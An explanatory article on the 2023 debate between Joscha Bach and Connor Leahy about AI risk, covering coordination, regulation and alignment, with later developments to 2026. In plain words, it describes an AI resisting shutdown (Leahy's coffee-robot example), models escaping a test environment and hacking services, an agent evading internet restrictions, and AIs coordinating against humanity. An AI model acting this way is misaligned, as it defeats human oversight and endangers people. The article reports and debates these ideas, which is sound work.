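# The 2023 debate between Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy on AI risk

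## The debate, its two speakers and the surviving record

In June 2023 the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy, then chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture, debated whether advanced AI endangers humanity and what anyone could do about it. The debate lasted about ninety minutes and took place on Machine Learning Street Talk, a podcast and YouTube channel about AI research. Neither man doubted that machines as capable as humans are possible or that they might arrive soon. Leahy held that humanity is lost unless people act together to control the technology, while Bach held that nobody can stop it and that the task is to build AI that shares purposes with people.

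### The terms of the argument

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people across the full range of mental work. An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Loss of control matters here because people could survive the arrival of AGI and still have no say in what happens to them.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people intend or value. Leahy explained why this might be hard in a Clearer Thinking interview, *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), released on 22 June, the same week as the debate. In his example, someone tells a robot with AGI to fetch coffee as fast as possible. The robot breaks through a wall and runs over the cats, and its owner reaches for the off switch. The robot works out that it can't deliver the coffee if it is switched off, so it stops the owner.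 Leahy argued that the robot needs only a goal and the ability to work out what gets in its way, not consciousness or a will to live. He added that almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, knowledge and resources, so a very capable system would tend to push aside whoever else wanted them.

The interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, raised the objection that a really intelligent robot would know its owner didn't mean that. Leahy agreed that it might know, but he worried about whether it would care. He said ChatGPT can explain quite well what its makers want from it, but a user with the right prompt can get it to ignore that. The coffee robot is a simplified case because it assumes a machine that considers only one goal, and Leahy himself called it the "old school" answer. His newer answer was that companies whose value depends on selling AI won't want to switch it off, and that hobbyists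 run open-source models on their own computers, so no single switch can turn them all off.

Coordination means people, firms or states working together toward a goal that none of them can reach alone. A laboratory that stops building stronger models while its rivals continue has mostly just removed itself from the race, so a halt needs many parties to stop together. The default outcome is what happens if nobody deliberately tries to change course. Coherence, a word both men used often, is the degree to which the parts of a mind or a society act as one agent with consistent aims.

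### The programme and the two speakers

Tim Scarfe runs Machine Learning Street Talk, and Keith Duggar appears on it regularly. Both hold doctorates, and the show leans technical. Its guests in the first half of 2022 included the neuroscientist Karl Friston and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Bach was already familiar to its audience and had featured in an April 2022 special on emergence, the way simple parts acting together produce complex behaviour. Scarfe seems to have taken part in the debate between Bach and Leahy, because about fourteen minutes in, Leahy included "Tim" among the people he did not want to die.

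Scarfe, on whose show Leahy was arguing, was a sceptic about AI risk. That same month, in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Munk Debate on AI*, he and a guest, David Foster, reviewed another public debate on AI risk and found the arguments largely speculative. They complained that the physicist Max Tegmark had offered no credible mechanism by which AI would cause extinction. A later disclaimer on the programme described both the belief in existential risk from AGI and the opposite belief, that people should accelerate the technology, as "quite extreme". None of this shows that Scarfe biased the conversation between Bach and Leahy.

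Leahy came to the subject by building the technology. He co-founded and led EleutherAI, an online community of volunteers who worked in the open on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Many people who wanted to learn about these models or about alignment started there. He then left to co-found Conjecture, a closed company, to work on keeping AI systems within known bounds and open to correction. He was its chief executive at the time of the debate and until 2026, according to the Modern CTO Podcast.

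His fears in mid-2023 were quite specific. He told Greenberg that he expected the world to end through systems like AutoGPT, a program that ran OpenAI's model GPT-4 in a loop. The program had the model set itself a sub-goal, search the web or run some code, read the result, save what seemed useful and decide on the next step. Leahy did not think the version of that spring was dangerous. He thought the remaining weaknesses were a matter of engineering. (When he first tried it, the goal that the program offered as an example was to make as much money as possible.)

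Bach is a cognitive scientist who grew up in East Germany, studied computer science in Berlin and took a doctorate in cognitive science at Osnabrück. He works mainly on cognitive architectures, computer models of how perception, emotion and motivation fit together in a single mind. His architecture, MicroPsi, simulates agents that act on needs and feelings as well as what they perceive, and he set out the theory behind it in a 2009 book, *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence*. He is also known for his views on machine consciousness. He argues that only the simulation a brain runs can be conscious, and not the brain itself or any other physical thing. If he is right, there is no obvious reason why a computer could not run such a simulation too.

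According to an earlier Clearer Thinking episode, Bach did research at the MIT Media Lab and Harvard, then became vice president for research at a San Francisco startup before joining Intel Labs as a principal researcher. He still had that title in July 2022, when Intel recorded a conversation with him about machine consciousness for its podcast. It is less certain that he still held it in June 2023, because by that summer he was describing himself in his newsletter simply as an AI researcher and cognitive scientist.

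Bach thought AGI would probably turn out well, though he said that clear predictions were hard to make with so many factors in play. His position was easy to misread. Michaël Trazzi, host of the interview series The Inside View, had once drawn a joke chart that sorted well-known people by whether they expected AGI soon and whether they expected it to turn out well. He put Bach near Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that AGI will probably kill everyone. When Trazzi showed him the chart, Bach moved himself well away from Yudkowsky.

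### The spring of 2023

The two men met at the end of spring 2023, by which time it had become respectable to worry publicly about extinction. In March, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to cover every key actor, and governments were to impose it if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Fortune (2023) named Leahy among the first 1,100 or so signatories, along with Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. That week he told Fox News that the risk was "human extinction".

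A second statement followed on 30 May from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Its single 22-word sentence ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Sam Altman of OpenAI signed it, though he had faulted the March letter for lacking technical nuance, as Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. Leahy and two colleagues from Conjecture are on the list of signatories archived the next day with the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023).

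The March letter asked for a halt, but anyone could sign the May sentence without agreeing to slow down, and the people racing to build AGI did sign it. Leahy signed both, so when he argued with Bach about whether people can steer AI, he was defending a halt he had already asked for.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign the May statement or any like it, and The Decoder's *Existential risk* found no one from Meta on the list. The same article referred readers who wanted the case for worry to a recent Machine Learning Street Talk episode with Leahy. He appeared on the programme often in those months. He debated the investor Joseph Jacks there live on 31 May, and the programme also announced a live discussion between him and the software engineer Grady Booch, with Scarfe as moderator. In that announcement, Machine Learning Street Talk called Leahy the main spokesperson for the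 AI alignment movement, which helps to explain why it kept inviting him to make the case.

Two days after the podcast of the Bach debate came out, a much larger audience heard a similar question debated on 22 June at the Munk Debate, a public event organised by a Canadian foundation. Bengio and Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. According to the post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 67% of the audience sided with Bengio and Tegmark before the debate began. So Leahy's conclusion was not a fringe one that month, at least among people who would attend such an event. Bach's position was harder to place, because he believed AGI was coming but was not alarmed by it.

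### The order of topics

Machine Learning Street Talk first released a live version of the debate and apologised for its poor quality. It posted an improved video, *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy* (2023), on 19 June 2023 and a podcast of 1 hour and 31 minutes the next day. Even in the podcast, Bach is hard to hear for the first ten minutes. The video and podcast have the same list of chapters, and the lengths below are calculated from the starting times.

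| Start | Chapter | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00:00 | Introduction and Background | 2 min 54 s |
| 0:02:54 | Different Perspectives on AGI | 11 min 5 s |
| 0:13:59 | The Importance of AGI | 9 min 25 s |
| 0:23:24 | Existential Risks and the Future of Humanity | 12 min 57 s |
| 0:36:21 | Coherence and Coordination in Society | 4 min 32 s |
| 0:40:53 | Possibilities and Future of AGI | 3 min 15 s |
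| 0:44:08 | Coherence and alignment | 24 min 24 s |
| 1:08:32 | The role of values in AI alignment | 10 min 1 s |
| 1:18:33 | The future of AGI and merging with AI | 3 min 41 s |
| 1:22:14 | The limits of AI alignment | 52 s |
| 1:23:06 | The scalability of intelligence | 3 min 9 s |
| 1:26:15 | Closing statements and future prospects | about 5 min |

Early in the debate, Bach said that he expected AGI within the lifetimes of those present and called it one of the most exciting developments in the history of philosophy and science. He then described the groups that had formed around AI and how their incentives shape their beliefs. Leahy's first long turn, around the fourteenth minute, was more personal. He talked about his mother, his friends and not wanting them to die. The two then discussed nuclear weapons and the fragility of civilisation, and later whether a society can act as one agent.

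The longest chapter by far, on coherence and alignment, takes up more than a quarter of the recording. That chapter and the next, on values, which briefly turns to free will, contain much of the philosophical disagreement. The later discussions of merging with machines, the limits of alignment and how far intelligence can scale last less than eight minutes in total, so the speakers give their opening positions on those subjects but don't argue much about them. In his closing statement, Leahy said that he would like the future Bach described, with people and a friendly AGI living side by side, but that he didn't think anyone would get there by default.

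### What the record consists of

The recording is the only complete source. The show notes contain a short summary and link to a transcript with a longer one. The short summary, which appears for instance in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy on AI risk* (2023), is the version of the debate most people will have read. It is a fair guide to the subjects, but it softens the tone. In it, Leahy believes that the default outcome likely leads to "an undesirable scenario". A viewer's comment under the video quotes him as saying, "By default, humanity ends in ruin." The summary also describes both men as expressing optimism about beneficial AGI, which is true of Leahy only with the qualification that he thought much had to change first.

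The summary may also divide the ideas between the speakers too neatly. It credits Bach with the argument that general intelligence comes from civilisation and not from individuals. But the viewer also quotes Leahy, at about 38 minutes, as saying that much of human intelligence sits outside the brain, in tools, culture and social networks. Both men probably believed something of the sort, which would make it common ground rather than a point for Bach.

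The fifteen time-stamped quotations, seven from Bach and eight from Leahy, come from a comment on a copy of the video page. They fit the published chapters well. The remark about ruin, for example, falls in the chapter on coordination. But some of the wording looks like the product of automatic transcription errors, such as an AGI with "random mass values" and a good outcome that is "a very non our trajectory". The quotations are therefore good evidence of what each man argued and roughly when, but weaker evidence of his exact words. One viewer chose them, so a remark's absence from the list doesn't show that it wasn't made.

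A second source, The Inside View's *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*, records Bach's views much more fully. Trazzi thought the debate was "quite short" and wanted to continue it in more depth, so he interviewed Bach for over three hours. The interview took place in late July 2023 at the earliest, because it opens with a post Bach had written a few days before comparing the films *Barbie* and *Oppenheimer*, which both came out on 21 July. It also covers nuclear weapons, regulation and whether Bach would ever delay AI. Trazzi put several of Leahy's arguments to Bach directly, including "if you don't do that, you die Joscha. You die".

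By the time of the interview, Bach had had at least a month to think, and Leahy was not there to respond. The interview is therefore a better source for Bach's beliefs than the recording, but only the recording can show how well he defended them against Leahy.

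## Whether AI development can be steered: Leahy's case for coordination and Bach's reply

Bach and Leahy started from similar views of humanity's situation. Bach expected AGI "quite possibly very soon" and compared civilisation to "an irresponsible child", playful and curious but with no sense of duty to its own survival. Leahy later said, "By default, humanity ends in ruin." Bach's two remarks are among the quotations that a viewer posted under Machine Learning Street Talk's video, *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy* (2023).

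Bach later used almost the same words as Leahy. "Per default, our species is going to expire," he told Trazzi in The Inside View interview. But while Leahy was talking about a species that can't coordinate and now faces AGI, Bach meant that our population has grown very quickly from a few hundred million to several billion and will probably crash, with or without AI. He expected technological civilisation to fail, though not necessarily every human to die.

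Trazzi objected that "dead by default" could mean an asteroid some time in the next million years or most people dying within a century or two, and that the second claim is much stronger. He asked how likely it was that half of humanity would die in the next fifty years from causes other than AI. Bach said he couldn't put a number on it. The case for delaying AGI depends a lot on that probability. If civilisation is about to fail anyway, AGI might save it, but if it has centuries left, waiting thirty years for safer AGI does fairly little harm.

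Bach saw AGI as a possible rescue. He imagined everyone asking an AI what each of their decisions, even which product to buy, would mean for the species. That might give humanity the coherence it lacks. Trazzi replied that an AI able to give such good advice would also be close to being able to take over, so people would have little time to use the advice.

### Leahy's argument for trying

Leahy's argument starts from the claim that if the members of any intelligent species can't work together, they can't secure what they value, whatever that is. He called AGI "the latest step in this chain" and said that many of the arguments about it also apply to nuclear war.

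AGI is a harder test of human coordination than nuclear weapons because AIs might coordinate better than people do. In the debate, Leahy described several AIs with more or less random values joining forces against humanity, which they can do because they are coherent and humanity isn't.

According to the summary by Machine Learning Street Talk, Leahy accepted that AI progress has limits but thought humanity would be in danger long before AI reached them, since even modestly superhuman systems could upset the existing order. He explained why in June 2025 on The Great Simplification, a podcast hosted by Nate Hagens. In his example, an AI is only as good as the best human scientist but runs a thousand times faster and never sleeps. It would do more than two years of work every day, and a hundred thousand copies could share whatever any one of them learned. Hagens pointed out that scientists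 still have to go out and take measurements, of plankton for example. Leahy agreed but said that AI research is an exception because software can do it at software speed. An AI as good as the best engineers could therefore build a better one, which could build a better one still.

Leahy told Bach that if people can't steer AI development, "you should go spend time with your family until it's over". He thought they could, given enough time and effort, and according to the summary, he called regulation difficult but worth exploring. The remark about family gives people a reason to try even at long odds, but it isn't evidence of what the odds are. It also leaves out a third option. Bach thought nobody could stop AGI, but he still wanted to influence who builds it and what it is like.

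### The nuclear precedent

According to the programme's summary, Bach replied in the debate that global control of AI is unrealistic, and that regulation might address some concerns but couldn't stop progress. He explained his reasons at more length to Trazzi, starting with the same precedent as Leahy.

Bach argued that the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, which people who want to control AGI often cite as a precedent, came from countries that already had the bomb stopping others from getting it while keeping their own. He cited Ukraine, which surrendered the weapons on its territory in return for promises about its borders and then couldn't enforce them. He meant the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, which he misnamed. Its signatories promised to respect Ukraine's borders but, contrary to what he suggested, didn't commit to defending them. Bach concluded that every major power will experiment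 with building AGI, because a power without it risks living in a world that someone else controls.

This is a good argument against expecting powerful states to trust each other enough to give up an advantage, but a weaker one for the claim that they never restrain themselves. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which all already had nuclear weapons, agreed to stop testing them in the atmosphere.

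Bach also thought that building nuclear weapons had in some sense worked out, because they had prevented a third world war. That part of the comparison doesn't carry over easily to AGI. Deterrence needs at least two sides that can still hurt each other, whereas in Bach's own account of the race, one side gets AGI first and controls the world. Leahy drew the opposite lesson, saying "No one wins a nuclear war and no one wins an AGI race" in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, recorded while he still ran Conjecture.

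### Whether delay improves anything

Bach doubted that slowing AI down would help, even if people could do it. "Whenever does anything get better when you delay it?" he asked Trazzi. Trazzi offered the Cuban missile crisis as an example, because people held off from using nuclear weapons. Bach answered that this wasn't a delay, since nobody had planned a nuclear war and then postponed it. He was right that "delay" was the wrong word, but this doesn't refute Trazzi's point that holding back can be the best move when a mistake is irreversible.

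Bach argued that if governments had slowed down the development of cars, cars would have arrived later and been no safer, because people learn how to make a technology safe by using it. He also imagined an internet on which anyone who wanted to start a platform like Facebook first had to spend millions or even billions of dollars on an approval process. Regulators, he argued, would have foreseen the pornography and illegal copying and stopped the whole thing. Trazzi pointed out that the internet does have laws, including laws against child abuse material. Bach agreed, and said those laws work fairly well because lawmakers wrote them after seeing what had gone wrong.

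Trazzi then asked whether people should just wait for bad things to happen with AI. Bach didn't answer directly and turned to the benefits of self-driving cars. The question is central because people can learn from an accident only if someone survives it, and Leahy claims that an AGI accident, unlike a car crash, might end the human race. Bach conceded that AI could be the first technology for which the usual pattern fails, though he said that would be "somewhat surprising".

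Bach later dropped the comparison with nuclear weapons and said that AI is more like photosynthesis. He asked Trazzi to imagine a bacterium that foresees photosynthesis and wants to delay it for a few billion years because it will displace so many existing organisms. The delay would have prevented nearly all later life on the planet, including us. Trazzi liked the analogy but thought it left out the odds. He said the bacterium wouldn't start the new process if it had a 10% chance of working and a 90% chance of killing everything. Bach offered no odds of his own and moved on to *The Lord of the Rings*. Elsewhere in the interview, he called the deliberate destruction of humanity by AGI possible but not very likely.

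Bach also had more practical objections to regulation. He thought regulators have the wrong incentives and would mostly prevent useful AI. His example was Europe's data protection law, whose most visible result is the cookie banner, which does nothing to stop hackers or careless companies from exposing personal data. He also criticised a proposed European rule against AI that models emotions, since he would like to use such a tool to monitor his own mental states. When Trazzi asked what he would do as president of the United States, he said every new law should specify a measurable benefit and lapse if it failed to deliver it. That test is sensible for cookie banners but hard to apply to a law against a catastrophe that has never happened, because if the catastrophe didn't occur, it would be unclear whether the law had worked or had been unnecessary.

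Trazzi distinguished whether slowing down would be good from whether it is possible, two questions that Bach tended to treat as one. He accepted that nobody could stop AI completely but thought some slowing was possible and useful, perhaps through a limit on the most powerful chips. Bach himself had said that a serious attempt at prevention would need such a limit, but he doubted it would be enough. Someone might combine a hundred copies of an existing language model into an AGI, or a shortage of chips might push researchers towards designs that need far less computing power. He also said that AI research was "still too slow".

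### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Bach compared humanity to locusts, which are normally harmless grasshoppers but can switch to breeding fast and stripping the land. Once enough of them have switched, he said, the rest have to follow or lose out, and the outcome is bad for all of them. He admitted he might have the biology wrong, but he thought people were in the same position, because any group that restrains itself gets overtaken by groups that don't.

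This is a prisoner's dilemma, where each party gains by defecting but all would be better off if all cooperated. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from either man. Two developers each choose to hold back or race to AGI, and a higher number is better for the developer who gets it.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
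| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Either way, A does better by 1 if it races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

If an enforcer fines every developer who races, a fine above 1 outweighs the gain from racing and makes holding back the better choice, whatever the other developer does. If the enforcer catches only half of the racers, the fine has to be above 2.

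Repetition can also help. Suppose the two developers play round after round, and each will race forever once the other has raced. If neither races, each gets 3 every round. A developer who races first gets 4 once and then 1 in every later round. Holding back therefore gives a higher expected total as long as the chance of another round is always above one in three. But this works only if the loser can retaliate. If the first developer to reach AGI wins for good, getting 4 in every later round while the other gets 0, then racing gives a higher total however long the game goes on.

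Bach explained both of these solutions to Trazzi. In his example, drivers would all like to go as fast as possible, but if everyone did, crashes would block the road. So they pay taxes for police who fine them for speeding, and on average everyone arrives sooner. He also said that players who expect to keep meeting indefinitely should basically never defect, which is the source of his phrase "the longest game".

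Trazzi never asked Bach outright why he didn't want traffic police for AI, but other parts of the interview suggest an answer. No authority stands above the United States, Russia and Iran that could penalize them the way a government fines its own drivers. Bach also expected people to build AI in their basements, where it would be harder to police than speeding on public roads. He thought AI was so useful that a hedge fund, for instance, would be stupid not to try. He compared himself to a hobbit, who can't turn the dark lord Sauron into a hobbit by setting a good example.

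The argument about basements is the weakest of these. Trazzi pointed out that a leading training run already cost about a hundred million dollars and that the price was rising. Bach answered that this was only the budget of a big Hollywood film. That may be true, but few people can run a project that size in secret. As long as the most capable systems need that much money and hardware, an enforcer has relatively few developers to watch. The more efficient designs Bach worried about would make the enforcer's job much harder.

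Leahy agreed that a single developer can't end the race by dropping out. He told the Future of Life Institute's podcast that racing might be rational given a developer's own incentives, and that people who care enough about the danger to stop tend to leave the leading companies, leaving them to people who care less. But he rejected the excuse that someone else will build AGI anyway. He said a developer who really felt trapped would go to the president, the United Nations and every newspaper, and ask for help stopping everyone at once.

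He also disputed the 4 in the table. If nobody can control AGI, the lone racer dies along with everyone else and gets 0. A developer who expects the other to hold back then has no reason to race, even without a fine. But a developer who expects the other to race loses nothing by racing too, so the two need a way to check on each other. Both also need to believe that winning the race is worth nothing, which helps explain why Leahy has since put so much effort into persuading people of the danger.

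### What each man argued later

Leahy, who used to build AI systems, has left Conjecture and now leads the American work of ControlAI. The group wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. His title is US Director on the group's website and US executive director in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* (August 2026). ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. It doesn't support moratoriums on data centres, because it thinks they don't address the risk of extinction.

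Leahy's proposal is now much more specific than it was in the debate. He wants governments to treat an attempt to build superintelligence like an attempt to build a nuclear bomb, which is a crime even if it fails. He set out the details in mid-2026 in Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*. Governments would regulate the steps that lead to superintelligence, especially AI that builds better AI, and the United States and China would check each other's compliance.

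The host, Joel Beasley, asked where ordinary AI ends and superintelligence begins. Leahy said nobody knows, and compared the situation to driving towards a cliff in thick fog, where the only sensible choices are to stop or to drive very slowly. For legal purposes, ControlAI uses a Senate bill's definition, which covers autonomous software able to threaten the existence of the US government. Leahy admitted that this definition is broad. It is also hard to apply in advance, because a developer may not know that a system meets it until the system is built, which is presumably why he also wants to regulate the earlier steps.

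Beasley also thought that only a disaster on the scale of 9/11 would get such a law passed. Leahy replied that there had already been many warnings and little had followed. He thought a crisis produces good laws only if people have spent years beforehand preparing bills and building public support. This is also a reply to Bach's account of the internet, in which laws follow harm.

Bach has moved the other way, or at least stated his view more sharply. In June 2025, Benzinga's *Delaying Artificial Intelligence The Real Existential Risk Says Joscha Bach* reported a talk at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness in which he said he was "much more afraid that we don't build AI than that we build it". He cited climate change, supervolcanoes and humanity's failure to look after its own survival, and said something is certain to wipe us out eventually.

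That is true, but it doesn't show that anyone should hurry. A supervolcano that might erupt in the next hundred thousand years is no reason to build AGI this decade instead of next century. The argument works only if the danger is close. Bach's best candidate is his suggestion to Trazzi in 2023 that humanity may not be able to sustain its technology for many more decades, but he offered little evidence for it.

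### Pauses and chip controls in 2026

Since then, the leading developers have shown that they can at least pause. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company halted some training in response and kept its largest planned runs on hold. On 20 September, an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The company then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI would not restart the affected run and would begin a new one with more measures to keep the model aligned.

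These pauses are evidence against the idea that competition makes stopping impossible. They don't show that developers can hold back for long, because OpenAI stopped to make specific repairs and planned to resume. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke in August of the need to prepare for similar development elsewhere. The next day, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work but "neither is stopping".

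Some people at AI companies have begun to do roughly what Leahy asked of them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to help pace AI progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for a moderate slowdown, which is far short of a ban, and Sam Altman backed him, according to 北京商报.

Governments have also tried to control access to hardware. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for large-scale access by Chinese companies to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This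 is a forecast, not yet a measured effect, but it suggests that hardware controls can slow a serious developer more than Bach's talk of basements would lead one to expect.

But the rule closely resembles his account of nuclear weapons. The leading country is holding back a rival while its own companies carry on, so nobody has agreed to restrain themselves. Chinese developers can also get around the rule by training their models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reported that this could weaken the chip controls. American companies have started to block distillation, which has helped to delay the next flagship model from another Chinese developer, Z.AI. Meanwhile, Z.AI has released a smaller model with 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The company says a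 new design lets this model match others about three or four times its size, which is the kind of adaptation Bach warned about in 2023.

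## What an advanced AI should be aligned with: the dispute over agency and values

Even if people could steer AI development, they would still have to decide what to steer it towards. Leahy wanted AI to respect what people already care about. Bach thought human values were too varied and short-sighted to build an advanced mind around, and that such a mind should work out for itself what is worth doing.

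### Leahy's appeal to what people want

Leahy's starting point was that he didn't want himself, his mother, Tim or Joscha to die. A couple of minutes later, according to the quotations under MLST's video, he said he cared about his friends and family having a great time, not about "the unfolding of thermodynamic and efficient processes".

Bach often describes life as a struggle against entropy, the tendency of ordered things to fall into disorder, and he sees AGI as a possible next stage of that struggle. Leahy seems to argue that such a process could go very well and still leave everyone he loves dead.

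According to the programme's summary, Leahy thought that values most people endorse could help to align AI even if they disagreed about others. Not wanting to die is an obvious candidate. Trazzi, who later put Leahy's arguments to Bach for The Inside View, took the remark about Leahy's mother as the simplest moral truth Leahy was sure of. If a moral theory implied that someone should sacrifice her, Leahy would reject the theory and try another. Many philosophers similarly adjust their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit, a method John Rawls called reflective equilibrium.

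Leahy also accepted that the future Bach hoped for would be good. He said it would be fine if everyone had a "pocket AGI" that shared human values, reasoned coherently and became part of its owner's thinking. But he argued that "that doesn't happen by magic" and that someone has to work out how to build it, warning Bach that "if you don't do that, you die".

### Bach's account of agency and the longest game

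Bach doesn't think any individual is generally intelligent. He told Trazzi that he could never have worked out the nature of language in a single lifetime, and that his own intelligence depends on over a thousand years of other people's thinking. He didn't spell out what follows for alignment, but if intelligence belongs mostly to civilisation, it is less obvious that an AI should take its aims from individuals.

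Bach also thought that individuals determine their own values, so nobody can write down a single set of "human values" for a machine. He gave an example from the film *Conan the Barbarian*, in which warriors discuss what is best in life. One says the freedom of the prairie, and Conan says crushing your enemies. Bach thought this was an honest answer for a barbarian warrior, and that humanity includes people like him, such as Genghis Khan. A list of human values would therefore have to include Conan's or give a reason for leaving them out.

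In the same interview, Bach said that most people don't choose their values. He said they start life with certain leanings, and their surroundings shape much of the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that individuals determine their own values, but it doesn't undermine his conclusion, because values differ between people and periods whether or not people choose them.

That is a good objection to giving an AI a complete and permanent list, but Leahy was asking for much less. Trazzi said he would be happy with a robot that fetches coffee without killing the baby or breaking the vase, which only requires the robot to do what its owner means. He asked Bach whether that would be a good outcome, but Bach talked about the political compass instead. Bach never explained why people who disagree about the good life couldn't agree on such a robot.

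Bach cares more about agency, the ability to change the future, than about intelligence. Living things use their agency to survive, and he thinks AI will have to do the same. He wants people to build agents that play the "longest game" possible, which means holding off entropy for as long as they can while doing interesting things. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Joscha Bach*, he explains the idea by comparing a cancer with the body it grows in. The cancer plays a shorter game than the body because it does well for a while, then kills the body and dies with it. Bach also judges values this way, and he considers Conan's values bad today because nobody can get very far with them.

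Bach thinks AGI should align itself with the best agent that people could form by acting together, which he calls "God". He borrows the idea from Thomas Aquinas but doesn't mean anything supernatural. In his view, a self is a model of an agent in one brain, and a god is a model of an agent spread over many brains. He thinks aligning AGI with people as they are would be a mistake, because they are "very transient and egotistical and stupid".

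The AGI would have to do this aligning itself. Bach distrusts training by reward and punishment. He says people lie either to get ahead or because they fear punishment, and that current training gives AI the second reason. Trazzi replied that all training puts some kind of pressure on a model, just as parents put pressure on children, so the question is which kind. When he asked whether Bach would punish his own children for anything, Bach said of course he would. He explained that his family is non-violent only because the parents have a monopoly on violence, which they have used once. Leahy could probably accept a similar arrangement between people and AI, but it works in a family because parents are stronger than small children, and people may not be stronger than an AGI.

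Bach also thinks that only a conscious AI could align itself, because it would need to reflect on what it is and how it relates to others. He told Trazzi that research into AI capable of sharing purposes with people is the most important safety research in the world and that nobody is doing it. He would start with a small system, perhaps as clever as a cat, and use safety protocols like those in biotechnology.

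### Whether the longest game includes people

All of this depends on whether an AI that aligned itself would want people around. Bach thought it would cooperate if it could work out that cooperating was right. He thought minds freed from the limits of a human brain would reach much the same perspective, whether they had started as Trazzi, Yudkowsky or himself.

Bach gave little evidence for this convergence. An AGI could understand the longest game and still prefer to do something else, just as Leahy feared that a machine might know what its owner wanted and not care. Bach said only that the AI "might decide to keep us around".

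His examples don't help much either. He said cats cooperate with people because otherwise they would have to find their own food. Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperate because each can punish the other later. An AGI that could run its own power stations and factories might need nothing from people and have little to fear from them, so neither reason would apply.

Even an AGI that did play the longest game might conclude that the planet would be better off without humans. It might agree with Bach, who told Trazzi that, from the perspective of life on Earth, humans are at best something like a tapeworm, and that we stop other intelligent species from emerging.

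Bach would see a future without people as a loss, but perhaps not a complete one. He expects humanity to die out or change beyond recognition eventually, and he once wrote that he wanted "our mind children", meaning AIs, to live even more than he wanted to live himself. When Trazzi asked whether he cared more about them than about his actual children, he said he cared about all his children. Trazzi also asked whether he would let his family die for a thousand new AGIs with richer experiences than theirs. Bach answered with his comparison between AI and photosynthesis, without saying yes or no. Leahy would presumably have said no at once. Better engineering might show whether people can live safely alongside AGI, but it can't settle how much a future without people would be worth.

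### Preferences and the is-ought problem

Bach's main philosophical objection to Leahy, as he explained it to Trazzi after the debate, was that a preference doesn't justify anything by itself. He connected this with the is-ought problem, which goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Hume noticed that writers on morality often move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Bach's example was that murder isn't good just because people commit it.

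Bach said you can't solve the problem by announcing a preference, because "I steal because I like chocolate" is no defence of stealing. He thought that if people have nothing but preferences, they are left with conflict and negotiation. He also thought Leahy treated his preferences as fixed when people can change them. For example, a parent may not feel like taking a child to the dentist, but learns to want to because the child needs to go.

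Whether this damages Leahy's case depends on what he is trying to show. His argument looks roughly like this:

1. Leahy wants his mother to live.
2. An AGI that nobody controls will probably kill her.
3. So Leahy has a reason to stop people from building one.

This argument doesn't require a full solution to the is-ought problem. Like "if you want to stay dry, take an umbrella", it makes sense without a theory of morality. Most people want their own mother to live, so they can make the same argument. For them, the doubtful part is step 2, which is a claim about AI rather than ethics.

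Leahy's preference isn't enough when he argues with someone who doesn't share it. A person who cares only about spreading consciousness through the universe could accept step 2 and keep building AI. To say that this person is doing something wrong, Leahy needs a moral premise, such as that nobody may gamble with other people's lives without their consent. Most people would accept that premise, but "I don't want my mom to die" doesn't prove it. The chocolate example doesn't prove Leahy wrong either, because he is closer to the shopkeeper than to the thief, since he isn't asking to take anything that belongs to someone else.

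The dentist example shows that people can override a preference, but the parent does so because of a stronger preference, for a healthy child. Bach justified this by saying that children carry the family into the future, which assumes that the family's future is worth having. He told Fridman that values are instruments for achieving "a world that you like", so his own account seems to rest on a preference too. He is right that any sensible "ought" has to take account of what is possible, but human survival and extinction are both possible, so this doesn't tell anyone which to aim for.

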